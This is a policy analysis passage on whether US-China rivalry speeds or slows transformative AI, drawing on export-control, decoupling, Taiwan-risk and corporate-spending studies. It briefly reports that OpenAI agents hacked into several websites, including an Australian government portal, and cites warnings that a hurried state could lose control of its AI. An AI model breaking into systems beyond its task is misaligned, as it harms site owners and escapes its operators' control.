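Weaker rules can speed up AI by saving developers time on permits and paperwork, or by letting them build systems that stricter rules would forbid. The Action Plan links deregulation directly to the race. The White House wants federal agencies to repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment" and to consider a state's AI laws before giving it money for AI. It also wants the Federal Trade Commission to review investigations begun under President Biden, and proposes faster permits for data centres,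 chip factories and power supply.

Most of these items were only proposals, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out in *Trump's Plan for AI*, but Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan to put some of them into effect. He had already revoked Biden's main order on AI. The White House complained that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which suggests that revoking it mainly removed rules that developers expected rather than rules that already slowed them down.

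Some deregulation would probably have happened without China. Eleven days after his second term began, Trump ordered agencies to cut regulation throughout the economy, and the Action Plan builds on that order. Vice President Vance has also argued that strict AI rules protect established companies from new ones, an argument that doesn't depend on foreign competition.

The events of 2026 are better evidence that rivalry matters. OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Such accidents often lead to new laws, but in September the US administration settled for a voluntary accord with six companies. The accord asks them to maintain internal controls, a safety team, independent audits and a board committee, but it creates no enforceable federal requirements, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy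 faces oversight gap*.

Trump told leaders of Asian and Pacific economies in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) noted his repeated warnings that international rules could hold the United States back in its race with China. But the two governments had agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents.

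### Several attempts at once

Competing centres can try different methods. If one organisation controlled all the money, a wrong decision could hold up progress for years. For example, Nikon and Canon gave up on EUV lithography, but ASML carried on.

Splitting the money has a cost, because each centre can then afford less. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any study. Suppose that a programme with budget b has a chance of k × b^g of building transformative AI in a given year. The constant k sets the general level of difficulty, and the power g shows how strongly the chance depends on spending. Now divide a fixed budget B equally among n centres. Each has a chance of k × (B/n)^g. If these chances are small and independent of one another, the chance that at least one centre succeeds is close to their sum:

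n × k × (B/n)^g = k × B^g × n^(1−g)

A single programme with the whole budget has a chance of k × B^g. Dividing the money equally among n centres therefore multiplies the total chance by n^(1−g). The table shows the result for six centres if a single programme would have a 2% chance each year. The yearly chances allow for two centres succeeding in the same year.

| Value of g | Total chance multiplied by | Chance of a success each year | Average wait |
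|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.8% | 21 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 50 years |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.8% | 123 years |

Six small programmes do better than one large one when g is below 1, because doubling a budget then less than doubles the chance of success, and they do worse when g is above 1. Nobody knows the value of g for transformative AI. It could be low if progress depends mainly on new ideas, because a small team can have a good idea, or high if progress depends on training ever larger models, because a sixth of the necessary compute may be of little use.

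The real division is also far from equal. Most frontier models come from two of the six economies, and by the estimates given earlier, the United States has about five times as much compute as China. Splitting a budget five to one between two programmes multiplies the total chance by 1.3 when g is 0.5 and by 0.8 when g is 1.5. Both results are much closer to 1 than those for six equal centres. The United States also has several competing developers, so it would keep some variety of methods even without a foreign rival.

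Supporters would object to the fixed budget because they expect rivalry to increase spending. If total spending grows by a factor m, the chance of success changes by a factor of m^g × n^(1−g). With six equal centres and g at 1.5, spending has to rise by about 82% to offset the division. If fear of falling behind led governments to double their budgets, success would become more likely even with the money divided among six centres.

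The assumption of independence leaves out more, because developers in different countries train similar models on similar chips and will all fail together if the common method has a basic flaw. In the extreme case, six equal programmes copy one another completely, and their total chance is that of a single programme with a sixth of the budget, which is 0.4 of the original chance even when g is 0.5. An earthquake or blockade in Taiwan could also set most developers back at once, because they depend on TSMC's factories. Spillovers, however, raise everyone's chances, because published research and open-weight models let each centre build on what the others have learned.

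### Where supporters and critics agree

Many people who fear an AI race expect it to speed up AI, as its supporters hope. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race would probably leave less time to work out how to make AI pursue the goals people intend (the alignment problem). They also expect it to weaken regulation and draw money away from safety research. Hendrycks and colleagues write that governments' hopes of military dominance are "stoking a bitter race to maximize AI capabilities", and warn that a state in a hurry could lose control of its AI.

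Business leaders have welcomed the same acceleration. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, praised the Action Plan's mission to "win the AI race and accelerate the development and use of AI" in a statement published by the American Presidency Project.

The argument about several attempts also has a pessimistic version. If developers disagree about whether a system is safe, the least cautious may go ahead, and this becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

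Some people both fear AI and want to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a lead over China and could later give up part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan works only if China does not attack first and the American government chooses safety once it has the lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration prioritizes safety.

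Companies and critics have very different aims, so their agreement that a race speeds AI up is some evidence that it does. But they often reason from the same precedent, the development of nuclear weapons, and the claim is useful to both. Companies can use it to ask for public support and fewer rules, and critics can use it to argue that an agreement between governments would allow more time.

Both may also overestimate how much of a race there is. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to China under certain conditions.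 China's president, Xi Jinping, has publicly called for cooperation and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But speeches are weak evidence of what a government is doing, and China's chip fund shows that it takes the competition seriously.

Even an exaggerated fear of a rival can lead a country to spend more on AI and weaken its rules. The fear may also become more accurate over time. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if the American account takes hold.

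## The view that rivalry slows AI down

Fear of a rival may make governments and companies spend more on AI, but the extra money brings transformative AI closer only if it buys chips and research that would not otherwise have existed. People who think rivalry slows AI down expect much of this money to pay for copies of factories and models that another economy already has. They also expect restrictions to take customers away from chip companies and to cut researchers off from one another's ideas. In the worst case, a war over Taiwan would stop most production of AI processors.

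### Paying twice for factories and models

A fixed cost stays the same however much a company produces. If a factory costs F to build, makes q chips over its life and spends c on labour and materials for each one, then:

Average cost of a chip = F/q + c

Suppose a chip factory has a fixed cost of $20 billion, each chip costs another $100 to make, and buyers want 100 million chips. One factory can supply them all for $300 each. If two economies each build their own factory and split the market equally, each chip costs $500.

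A second chip factory is wasteful only when it takes work from the first. While AI orders fill TSMC's most advanced lines, another good factory adds to the world's supply of processors.

A country can duplicate a foundry's buildings more easily than its experience. A foundry learns much more from its own output than from output abroad, so dividing production leaves each foundry with less experience. The table applies Goldberg and colleagues' formula to a large, fixed output of one type of chip, divided equally. It leaves out what foundries learn from making other types.

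| Number of centres | Unit cost with spillovers between centres | Unit cost without spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 123 | 129 |
| 6 | 158 | 192 |

The loss should be smaller when one company runs all the factories, because TSMC can send engineers from Taiwan to Arizona. American-made chips still cost over 25% more, according to industry executives cited in Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. The article attributes the difference to labour, materials, regulation and permits, so it does not confirm the calculation above. Taiwan has also insisted on using its newest processes at home first, which can leave American factories a generation behind.

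Training a frontier model is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once however many people use the model. If an American and a Chinese developer each train a similar model, the second adds little to what AI can do, though it may have used as much compute. A single developer with both budgets could have trained a larger model, which matters most if doubling a budget more than doubles the chance of success.

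Pooling compute would bring limited gains, however, because MUFG estimates that the United States already has about 75% of the world's total. Adding everyone else's would increase the American total by a third. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute doubles every seven months, and at that rate the American total grows by a third in about three months. Much of the duplication also happens inside the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their own models, and would presumably continue to if the governments stopped competing.

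A lasting reduction in compute growth would matter more. If the doubling time rose from seven months to eight, a hundredfold increase in compute would take about 53 months instead of 47. The case for a long delay therefore depends on whether separation would slow chip improvement or factory expansion year after year.

### The cost of separate technology blocs

Economists have mostly studied what separation would do to GDP. *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling* (Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues, 2021), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), covers three scenarios. In the first, China separates from the United States. In the second, it separates from the whole OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). In the third, the world splits around China, the United States and Germany. Each scenario has one version in which other countries still trade with everyone,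 and another in which they have to join whichever side they trade with most.

Cerdeiro and colleagues raised trade barriers in their model until at least 95% of the trade in electronics, machinery and transport equipment between rival sides disappeared. Economies then lose exports, learn less from foreign research, and move workers and capital into industries where they produce less. The table gives the long-run change in output from this shift of workers and capital alone.

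| Who separates | United States | China | Germany | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the US; others trade with both | −0.4% | −0.6% | 0.0% | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| China and the US; others join a side | −0.7% | −1.4% | −3.3% | −1.0% | −2.0% |
| China and the OECD; others join a side | −0.3% | −3.9% | −0.5% | −0.6% | −3.0% |
| China, the US and Germany; others join a side | −0.9% | −2.0% | −2.7% | −1.1% | −2.3% |

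The combined effects of technological decoupling would cost many economies about 5% of GDP, roughly ten times the estimated cost of the tariffs between the United States and China, according to Caixin's *IMF’s Berger Warns China Tech Decoupling Would Hurt Global Economy* (2021).

In the table, the United States loses least when the rest of the OECD sides with it, because it keeps its Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers. This weakens the view that rivalry slows AI down, since American companies train most frontier models. A leading country may even gain from separation while the world loses. *International Cooperation in an Age of Technological Competition* argues that a challenger can learn from a leader's technology, grow in its home market and then take over the world market, so the leader may do better by banning exports.

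Góes and Bekkers (2023), in *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation*, found larger losses, mainly for poorer countries. They sorted countries into a Western and an Eastern bloc by how they vote at the United Nations, which puts India in the same bloc as China, and ran their model to 2040. When trade between the blocs almost stops, real income falls by 1% to 8% in the Western regions and by 8% to 12% in the Eastern ones. When only trade in electronic equipment stops, the loss is 0.4% to 1.9%. Bekkers works at the World Trade Organization, but the paper does not represent the organization's views.

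Both results depend on how easily buyers can replace foreign goods. Economists measure this with a trade elasticity, roughly the percentage by which purchases from abroad fall when their cost rises by 1%. A higher elasticity means that losing a supplier does less harm. Cerdeiro and colleagues used 2.6 for electrical equipment and machinery, and Góes and Bekkers used 7.8 for electronic equipment. Models of this kind probably understate the damage to advanced chipmaking, because nobody can replace an EUV machine from ASML at any price, though either figure may be a reasonable average for laptops and cables.

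Estimates of the wider economic cost vary even more. IMF staff estimated the cost of divided trade at 0.2% to 7% of world output, and at 8% to 12% of output in some countries if technology is divided as well, RTTNews reported in 2023. A World Economic Forum report put the cost of escalating fragmentation at 6.4% of world GDP, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The WEF warns that global economic fragmentation is costing*, but that figure covers trade and finance in general.

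A loss of GDP is a poor measure of how much AI is delayed. If the stock of AI compute shrank by 5% along with the economy, about two weeks of growth at the present rate would replace it. Large losses could delay AI further if they made investors unwilling to pay for data centres. None of these estimates covers that possible effect on AI.

### Lost sales and research at American chip companies

Chip companies fund research on their next products largely from sales of their current ones. China buys about a quarter of the world's chips, so losing that market could slow the improvement of processors everywhere. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025, quantifies this argument.

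ITIF's model starts from the market in 2024. Chinese buyers spent $151.3 billion on chips and American firms supplied 50.7% of them, worth $76.7 billion. If the two countries separated completely, American firms would lose all of that in the first year. They spent 17.7% of their revenue on research and development (R&D) in 2024, and ITIF assumes that this share stays the same:

$76.7 billion × 17.7% = about $14 billion less R&D

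American chip companies spent $56.2 billion on R&D in 2024 and would lose about a quarter of that. ITIF expects the annual loss to reach about $17 billion after ten years, while foreign competitors pick up the sales American companies lose.

The scenario is hypothetical, and ITIF acknowledges that actual American controls are much narrower. The model represents the Entity List as a loss of only 10% of firms' Chinese revenue, which would cut their sales by $7.7 billion and their R&D spending by a little over $1 billion.

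ITIF calls its assumption of a fixed share for R&D conservative because companies usually cut research faster than revenue falls, but a company in a close AI race may protect its research and cut something else. ITIF also assumes that American firms cannot sell their unsold chips elsewhere. That may be realistic for ordinary chips, but American data centres would probably buy many of the AI processors that Nvidia could not sell to China.

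The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, had already looked for this kind of harm in company accounts. In its *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher studied the 30 companies in a leading index of chip shares, with data from 2017 to 2024. He used what managers told investors to decide which companies the restrictions had affected. He then used a simple form of difference-in-differences, comparing how R&D spending changed at affected and unaffected companies from the two years before each set of restrictions to the two years after.

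| Restriction | Affected companies | Unaffected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Entity List entry, May 2019: R&D spending | about +30% | about +30% |
| Huawei's Entity List entry, May 2019: patent filings | +21% | +12% |
| Controls on AI chips and equipment, October 2022: R&D spending | +68% | +27% |

Patent data for the second period were not yet available. Schumacher found no managers telling investors that the restrictions had reduced innovation, and concluded there was no substantial evidence of harm.

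The 68% growth in R&D at the affected companies does not mean that export controls help research. The 2022 controls covered AI processors and the equipment for making them, so the affected companies were the ones best placed to profit from the AI boom that began at about the same time. This makes the unaffected companies a weak comparison. Without the controls, R&D at the affected companies might have grown just as much, or more. CSIS also mentions new government subsidies and the companies' large market shares as possible reasons why research held up.

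ITIF and CSIS can both be right because they examined different situations. ITIF estimates what would happen if American firms lost every Chinese customer and nothing else changed. CSIS observed narrower restrictions at a time when demand from elsewhere was growing fast. CSIS also cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of American export controls in all industries since 1997, which found lower profits and employment at affected companies. Chip companies may suffer the same harm once AI demand weakens, but so far the firms that matter most for AI have had plenty of money for research.

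ITIF takes its main figures from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, many of which want to sell to China. Both think tanks accept corporate donations. ITIF's arithmetic is easy to check, so any bias is more likely to be in its choice of an extreme scenario.

### Shared knowledge and people who move

Separation would also prevent researchers from learning from one another. Cerdeiro and colleagues estimated how much countries gain from foreign research, using data by industry from 2000 to 2013:

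log of productivity = country and year effects + γ × log of domestic research + μ × log of accessible foreign research

Productivity here means output per worker. Research is the total of past R&D spending, with older spending counting for less. The weight on each foreign country's research depends on how often inventors would be expected to cite its patents, given distance, language and technical similarity. The coefficient μ measures how strongly productivity rises with foreign research.

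Foreign research added about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the leading countries. The United States contributed the most to the others' growth, followed by Japan. China contributed more than any of the European leaders, even after Cerdeiro and colleagues scaled down its R&D figures because the unadjusted ones produced implausibly large effects.

In their scenarios, these gains disappear for eight years and return over the next three. Productivity growth recovers, but the lost output does not. When only China and the United States separate, the United States loses almost as much from this effect as China does.

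In Góes and Bekkers's model, by contrast, innovation in the Western bloc hardly changes, and nearly all of the bloc's losses come from more expensive goods. They assume that producers get ideas from the foreign inputs they buy and that the best ideas come from the most productive economies, so rich countries in the model have little to learn from poorer ones.

The disagreement is over how much Americans learn from Chinese research, and neither model estimates this well for AI. China's average productivity is a poor measure of the quality of its best AI laboratories. The patent data end in 2013, before most of China's recent work on AI, and AI researchers often publish a method without patenting it. American developers can also study Chinese open-weight models without buying anything from China. Trade barriers would not prevent this unless governments also restricted those models.

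Neither model includes people who move between countries, as Morris Chang did before he founded TSMC, or joint research like the work behind EUV lithography. Visa limits and bans on joint projects could keep a good researcher away from the colleagues and compute that would make her most productive. She would probably continue her work at home, so the world would lose only part of it, and her own country might even advance faster. These restrictions would be most likely to delay the first transformative AI if they kept people out of the leading laboratories, which are mostly American and recruit from abroad.

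### An interruption in Taiwan

A conflict or blockade that stopped Taiwan's foundries would affect AI far sooner than lost research would. Taiwan makes 92% of the world's logic chips of 10 nanometres and smaller, according to the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of cutting-edge logic chips at 62%, probably because it defines the category more broadly. The higher figure is the better guide for AI processors because TSMC makes them on its most advanced lines.

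Several organisations have estimated what a conflict over Taiwan would cost the world economy. Rhodium Group, a research firm, published an estimate in 2022. Newsmax describes a confidential analysis that SIA commissioned the same year. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reports a Bloomberg estimate from January 2024.

| Estimate | Event | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SIA's analysis, in Newsmax | Loss of Taiwan's chips | Output: US −11%, China −16% |
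| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk |
| Bloomberg's 2024 estimate, in The Day | Blockade, first year | GDP: world −5%, US −3.3%, China −8.9% |
| Bloomberg Economics | War between the US and China, first year | GDP: world −9.6% ($10.6 trillion), US −6.6%, China −11%, EU −10.9%, Japan −14.7%, South Korea −23% |

Rhodium's researchers called their figure conservative and partial, according to Fox Business' *Blockade of Taiwan by China could cost world economy over $2 trillion*. The figure leaves out knock-on effects, whereas Bloomberg Economics' estimate includes lost trade, blocked shipping and falling markets. Even so, in SIA's analysis, the United States would lose more from missing chips alone than Bloomberg Economics estimates it would lose from a war.

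The economic damage depends largely on what manufacturers do when one chip is missing. Bloomberg Economics assumes that output falls in proportion to the supply of chips, so a blockade reduces production of advanced electronics by 60%. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely in a war, the world would lose more than 15% of GDP. Stockpiles would reduce the damage.

If deliveries of new processors stopped for a year, existing data centres would keep running, so AI would not stop. But the world would end that year with about 30% of the compute it would have had if compute had kept doubling every seven months. Developers could still look for better methods, but they would have to use the same chips for that research and for serving customers.

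The delay could also outlast the fighting. Bloomberg Economics expects a war would probably last a few months, but says military strikes, power cuts and a lack of engineers could put the factories out of action. Even an undamaged factory would need about twelve weeks to process its first new wafers. Funding for AI might fall before chips run short. CSIS's *Scared Strait* predicts that financial markets would react first and that production would suffer later, and Bloomberg Economics warns that American markets and investment depend heavily on optimism about AI.

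The delay from a war over Taiwan is the largest that anyone has attributed to rivalry, and one of the least certain. Bloomberg Economics considers war unlikely for now but thinks the risk is rising. It names a move by Taiwan towards independence as the most likely trigger, which has little to do with technology. Competition over chips has also given governments a reason to pay for factories outside Taiwan. Those factories raise costs in peacetime, but in a war they would be among the few places still able to make advanced processors.

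## The view that companies, not states, set the pace

Governments pay for only a small part of AI development, although they restrict trade in AI technology and could stop most of that trade by going to war. A few American companies pay for most AI development, and they compete with one another for customers and investors. Some people conclude that these companies would build frontier AI at nearly the same speed even if the United States and China were on good terms. A separate argument is that the two countries are not in the same race, because the Chinese government mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices.

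Either claim could be true without the other. American companies could set the pace even if the Chinese government were trying to overtake them, and the US government could rush to beat China even if China had different goals.

### Company spending and public budgets

In January 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned at least $640 billion in capital expenditure for the year, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their plans as of October at $720–740 billion, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. The October plans are about six times what the Manhattan Project would cost today at the same share of GDP, using the share given by Hendrycks and colleagues.

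Public budgets for AI are much smaller. The US Department of Defense raised its AI budget request from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) gives one public and one private figure for China. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, presented this work as testimony to a congressional committee in April.

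| Who spends | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | All capital spending in 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over $53 billion | AI, over three years |
| China's national venture capital fund | $138 billion | Robotics and other technology |
| US Department of Defense | $1.8 billion | AI, request for 2024 |

Even if the Chinese fund spent all its money in one year, that would be less than a fifth of what the four American companies spend. The companies' total overstates their spending on AI, because Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment. Its cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter. The figures for public spending are too low, because they leave out other departments, Chinese provinces and any secret programmes. Subsidies for chip factories would add tens of billions to public spending,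 but the gap would still be very large.

The companies give commercial reasons for spending so much. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity" and expects the company's cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's latest results. In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan says American developers are also racing one another to build AGI, and that this drives their spending on compute. Neither motive depends on competition with China. However, executives choose their words for investors, who care more about profits than national power.

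Those investors may also decide how long the spending lasts. The four companies and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations brought in, and only Microsoft brought in enough to cover its spending. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut within six months. Customers seem more committed. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies between May and July, and none of them planned to cut their AI budget.

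A fall in AI spending would show how much governments matter. If they let it happen, that would mean companies and their investors set the pace. If Washington stepped in with loans or orders because it feared losing ground to China, that would mean rivalry between states matters a great deal.

### What budgets cannot show

A small, early government investment can have large effects. Taiwan's early stake in TSMC, for example, helped create the company that now makes Nvidia's processors. A comparison of this year's budgets leaves out such investments.

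Governments also influence private spending without paying for it. They issue permits, set tariffs on chips and servers, and buy AI services. Permits matter most where electricity is short. Chan cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 9% of the country's electricity and more than double their use in 2024. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, said on the Brookings podcast that companies had announced far more data centres than they were on course to complete. He attributed much of the gap to permits and some of it to finance. A government that wanted to beat China could therefore speed up construction, at little cost to its budget, by approving power lines and data centres faster.

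Suppose that fear of China, by easing rules and permits, accounts for a tenth of what the four companies spend. That would be at least $72 billion a year, forty times the Pentagon's request. The effect on the date of transformative AI could still be small. If compute kept doubling every seven months, having a tenth less would delay reaching any given amount by about one month, and having half as much would delay it by seven months.

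The delay would be longer if fear of China kept spending growing for years after private investors would have stopped. Extra money also has less effect when suppliers are already at full capacity. In October, Microsoft cut its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered. In such a market, higher spending mostly decides who gets equipment first, at least until suppliers expand.

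The figures show that companies pay for most AI development, but no one can observe how fast those companies would have moved without tension between the United States and China.

### What the Chinese government wants from AI

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology that can improve manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and public services, and that they are not trying to achieve AGI. Their main programme for this is "AI Plus". According to Transformer, that plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer also notes that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a serious state AGI project would need to do.

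According to Chan, Chinese companies have similar priorities. They try to get good results from little compute, for example by building models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Many release open-weight models that customers can run cheaply. Robot makers such as Unitree, which made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, are putting AI into machines.

Chan attributes these choices partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of advanced chips and capital. This weakens the claim that China simply wants something different. A company that cannot train the largest models has good reason to work on cheaper ones. Its aims could change if it had more compute, and the government's aims could change too.

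The difference between pursuing AGI and pursuing wide use of AI may also matter less. Transformer reports that China's main economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in a newspaper article. Chinese policymakers may therefore be pursuing transformative AI without calling it AGI, by spreading capable systems through the whole economy. Their approach could affect when transformative AI arrives, especially if models are already good enough for many jobs and slow adoption is the main obstacle.

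Colin Kahl of Stanford University argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China compete in several fields with no common finish line. The fields include frontier models, compute, technical standards, and the use of AI in machines such as robots and weapons. Since a lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in another, he thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric" balance between two AI powers. American firms would stay ahead in the most advanced services, while Chinese firms would gain ground in cheaper models and physical applications. He expects American sales of H200 processors to China to make this outcome more likely.

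The article's title is stronger than its argument, because Kahl rejects the idea of a single race but still describes intense competition. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote earlier with Mitre, lists several contests, starting with a race to innovate. That race could speed up frontier AI even if the other contests had little effect on its pace.

### Does wide use matter more than being first?

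The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers a historical reason to think that companies set the pace. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with uses in many industries, such as electricity and computers, do the most for national power. Their benefits take decades to appear because firms in each industry have to learn how to use them. The country with enough trained engineers to spread the technology gains the most, whether or not it was the first to invent it.

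Japan is one of Ding's cases. In the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economic power. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because computers spread more widely through its economy, helped by a larger supply of software engineers.

If AI follows this pattern, a country loses little if a rival builds transformative AI a few months earlier. Governments would do better to pay for training and electricity than for a crash programme, and their rivalry would do little to make the first transformative AI arrive sooner. Edelman similarly says that AI's power comes from its spread through the economy.

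People who expect the first country to win everything think AI will break the pattern. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that once AI systems can do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve the next generation faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader could then develop weapons that other countries could not defend against. Ding's historical cases cannot settle whether this will happen, because technologies such as power stations could not design their own successors. His argument is most convincing if AI research still depends on people, scarce chips or slow experiments even after AI systems can do much of the work.

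Wide use of cheap Chinese models could also take away revenue that American developers need for training. Edelman said some American companies use Chinese open-weight models despite misgivings, because the models cost about 5% as much as American ones. Chan gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service system relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. If many more customers switched, American developers would find it harder to pay for new data centres, although customers would get useful AI sooner.

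### How companies promoted the idea of a race

The idea of an AI race with China spread in Washington after July 2017, when China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology companies soon used the idea to ask for public money. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was using the claim as a sales pitch.

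Military contractors made similar arguments. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion over the same period. The Pentagon may have wanted the products even without warnings about China.

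Other companies used the race to oppose regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gives examples in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline covering 2017 to 2023. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that privacy rights would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. The next year his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, cited China in arguing against breaking up large technology companies. In September 2021, twelve former security officials warned in a letter that new competition laws would help China. A week later, their ties to the companies those laws would affect became public.

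The same argument reappeared when lawmakers turned to AI itself. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In March 2025 OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the White House on AI policy, and used competition with China to argue for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data.

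*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. Its supporters argued that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The House of Representatives passed the proposal in May 2025, but it did not become law.

Companies also disagree about what the race requires. Anthropic has called for tighter export controls to keep China from building powerful AI first, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Transformer acknowledges that some of the people involved may still believe what they say.

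Transformer's main funder focuses on global catastrophic risks, so it also has a stake in this debate. Its article draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion about the origin of the race story, so the two works are not independent evidence on that point. But most of the lobbying is on the public record and doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation.

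This history supports the claim that American companies exaggerated China's pursuit of AGI. It fits less well with the claim that companies set the pace whatever governments do. Companies spent years asking for contracts, lighter rules and faster permits, presumably because they expected these to help their business. Lighter rules can increase profits without speeding up research, but faster permits for data centres would probably increase profits and speed up research.

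### Chinese ambitions and the effects of belief

Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. According to Transformer, the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI also want to build it. Even if the Chinese government had no interest in AGI, these companies could compete with American ones, just as American companies compete with one another.

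Chinese AI developers have far less money than American ones. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But Chan puts the best Chinese models only "several months or more" behind American ones. He attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, and partly to original research. Developers who rely heavily on distillation have trouble overtaking the models they copy. Original research could take Chinese developers further and make them real competitors to American ones.

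The Chinese government has also treated one part of AI development, making advanced chips without foreign help, as urgent. Chan compares this effort to the Manhattan Project and says that American export controls gave it much of its momentum. Transformer traces the controls of October 2022 partly to American officials' fear that whichever country built AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. That fear therefore helped to produce a large state programme in China, although Chinese policymakers had other goals for AI. The programme may in time give Chinese developers the compute to pursue AGI seriously.

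Belief in a race can also weaken the position of people who want to slow down. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

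## What earlier rivalries did to innovation

Rivalry between states over AI is only a few years old, but economists have had decades to study earlier technology races between governments. Those races usually raised public spending on research, but the research did not always produce what the governments wanted. For example, a race in the 1980s to build intelligent computers produced very little of the AI that its planners had promised.

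### Foreign threats and patents

Taylor's theory of creative insecurity predicts that countries in danger innovate more than safe ones. Taylor's *Why Are Some Countries Better at Science & Technology Than Others?* found that higher levels of external threat went together with higher rates of innovation between 1975 and 1995.

Matthew Brummer tested the idea in more detail in *Innovation and Threats* (2020). For each country and year, he identified the states that could plausibly threaten it and counted as unfriendly those whose alliances clearly differed from its own. He measured the threat as the unfriendly states' combined strength, using each state's average share of the world total in six statistics on population, economy and armed forces. A country with two unfriendly neighbours, one with 3% of the world's strength and one with 2%, would face a threat of 5%. If the stronger neighbour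 became an ally, the threat would fall to 2%.

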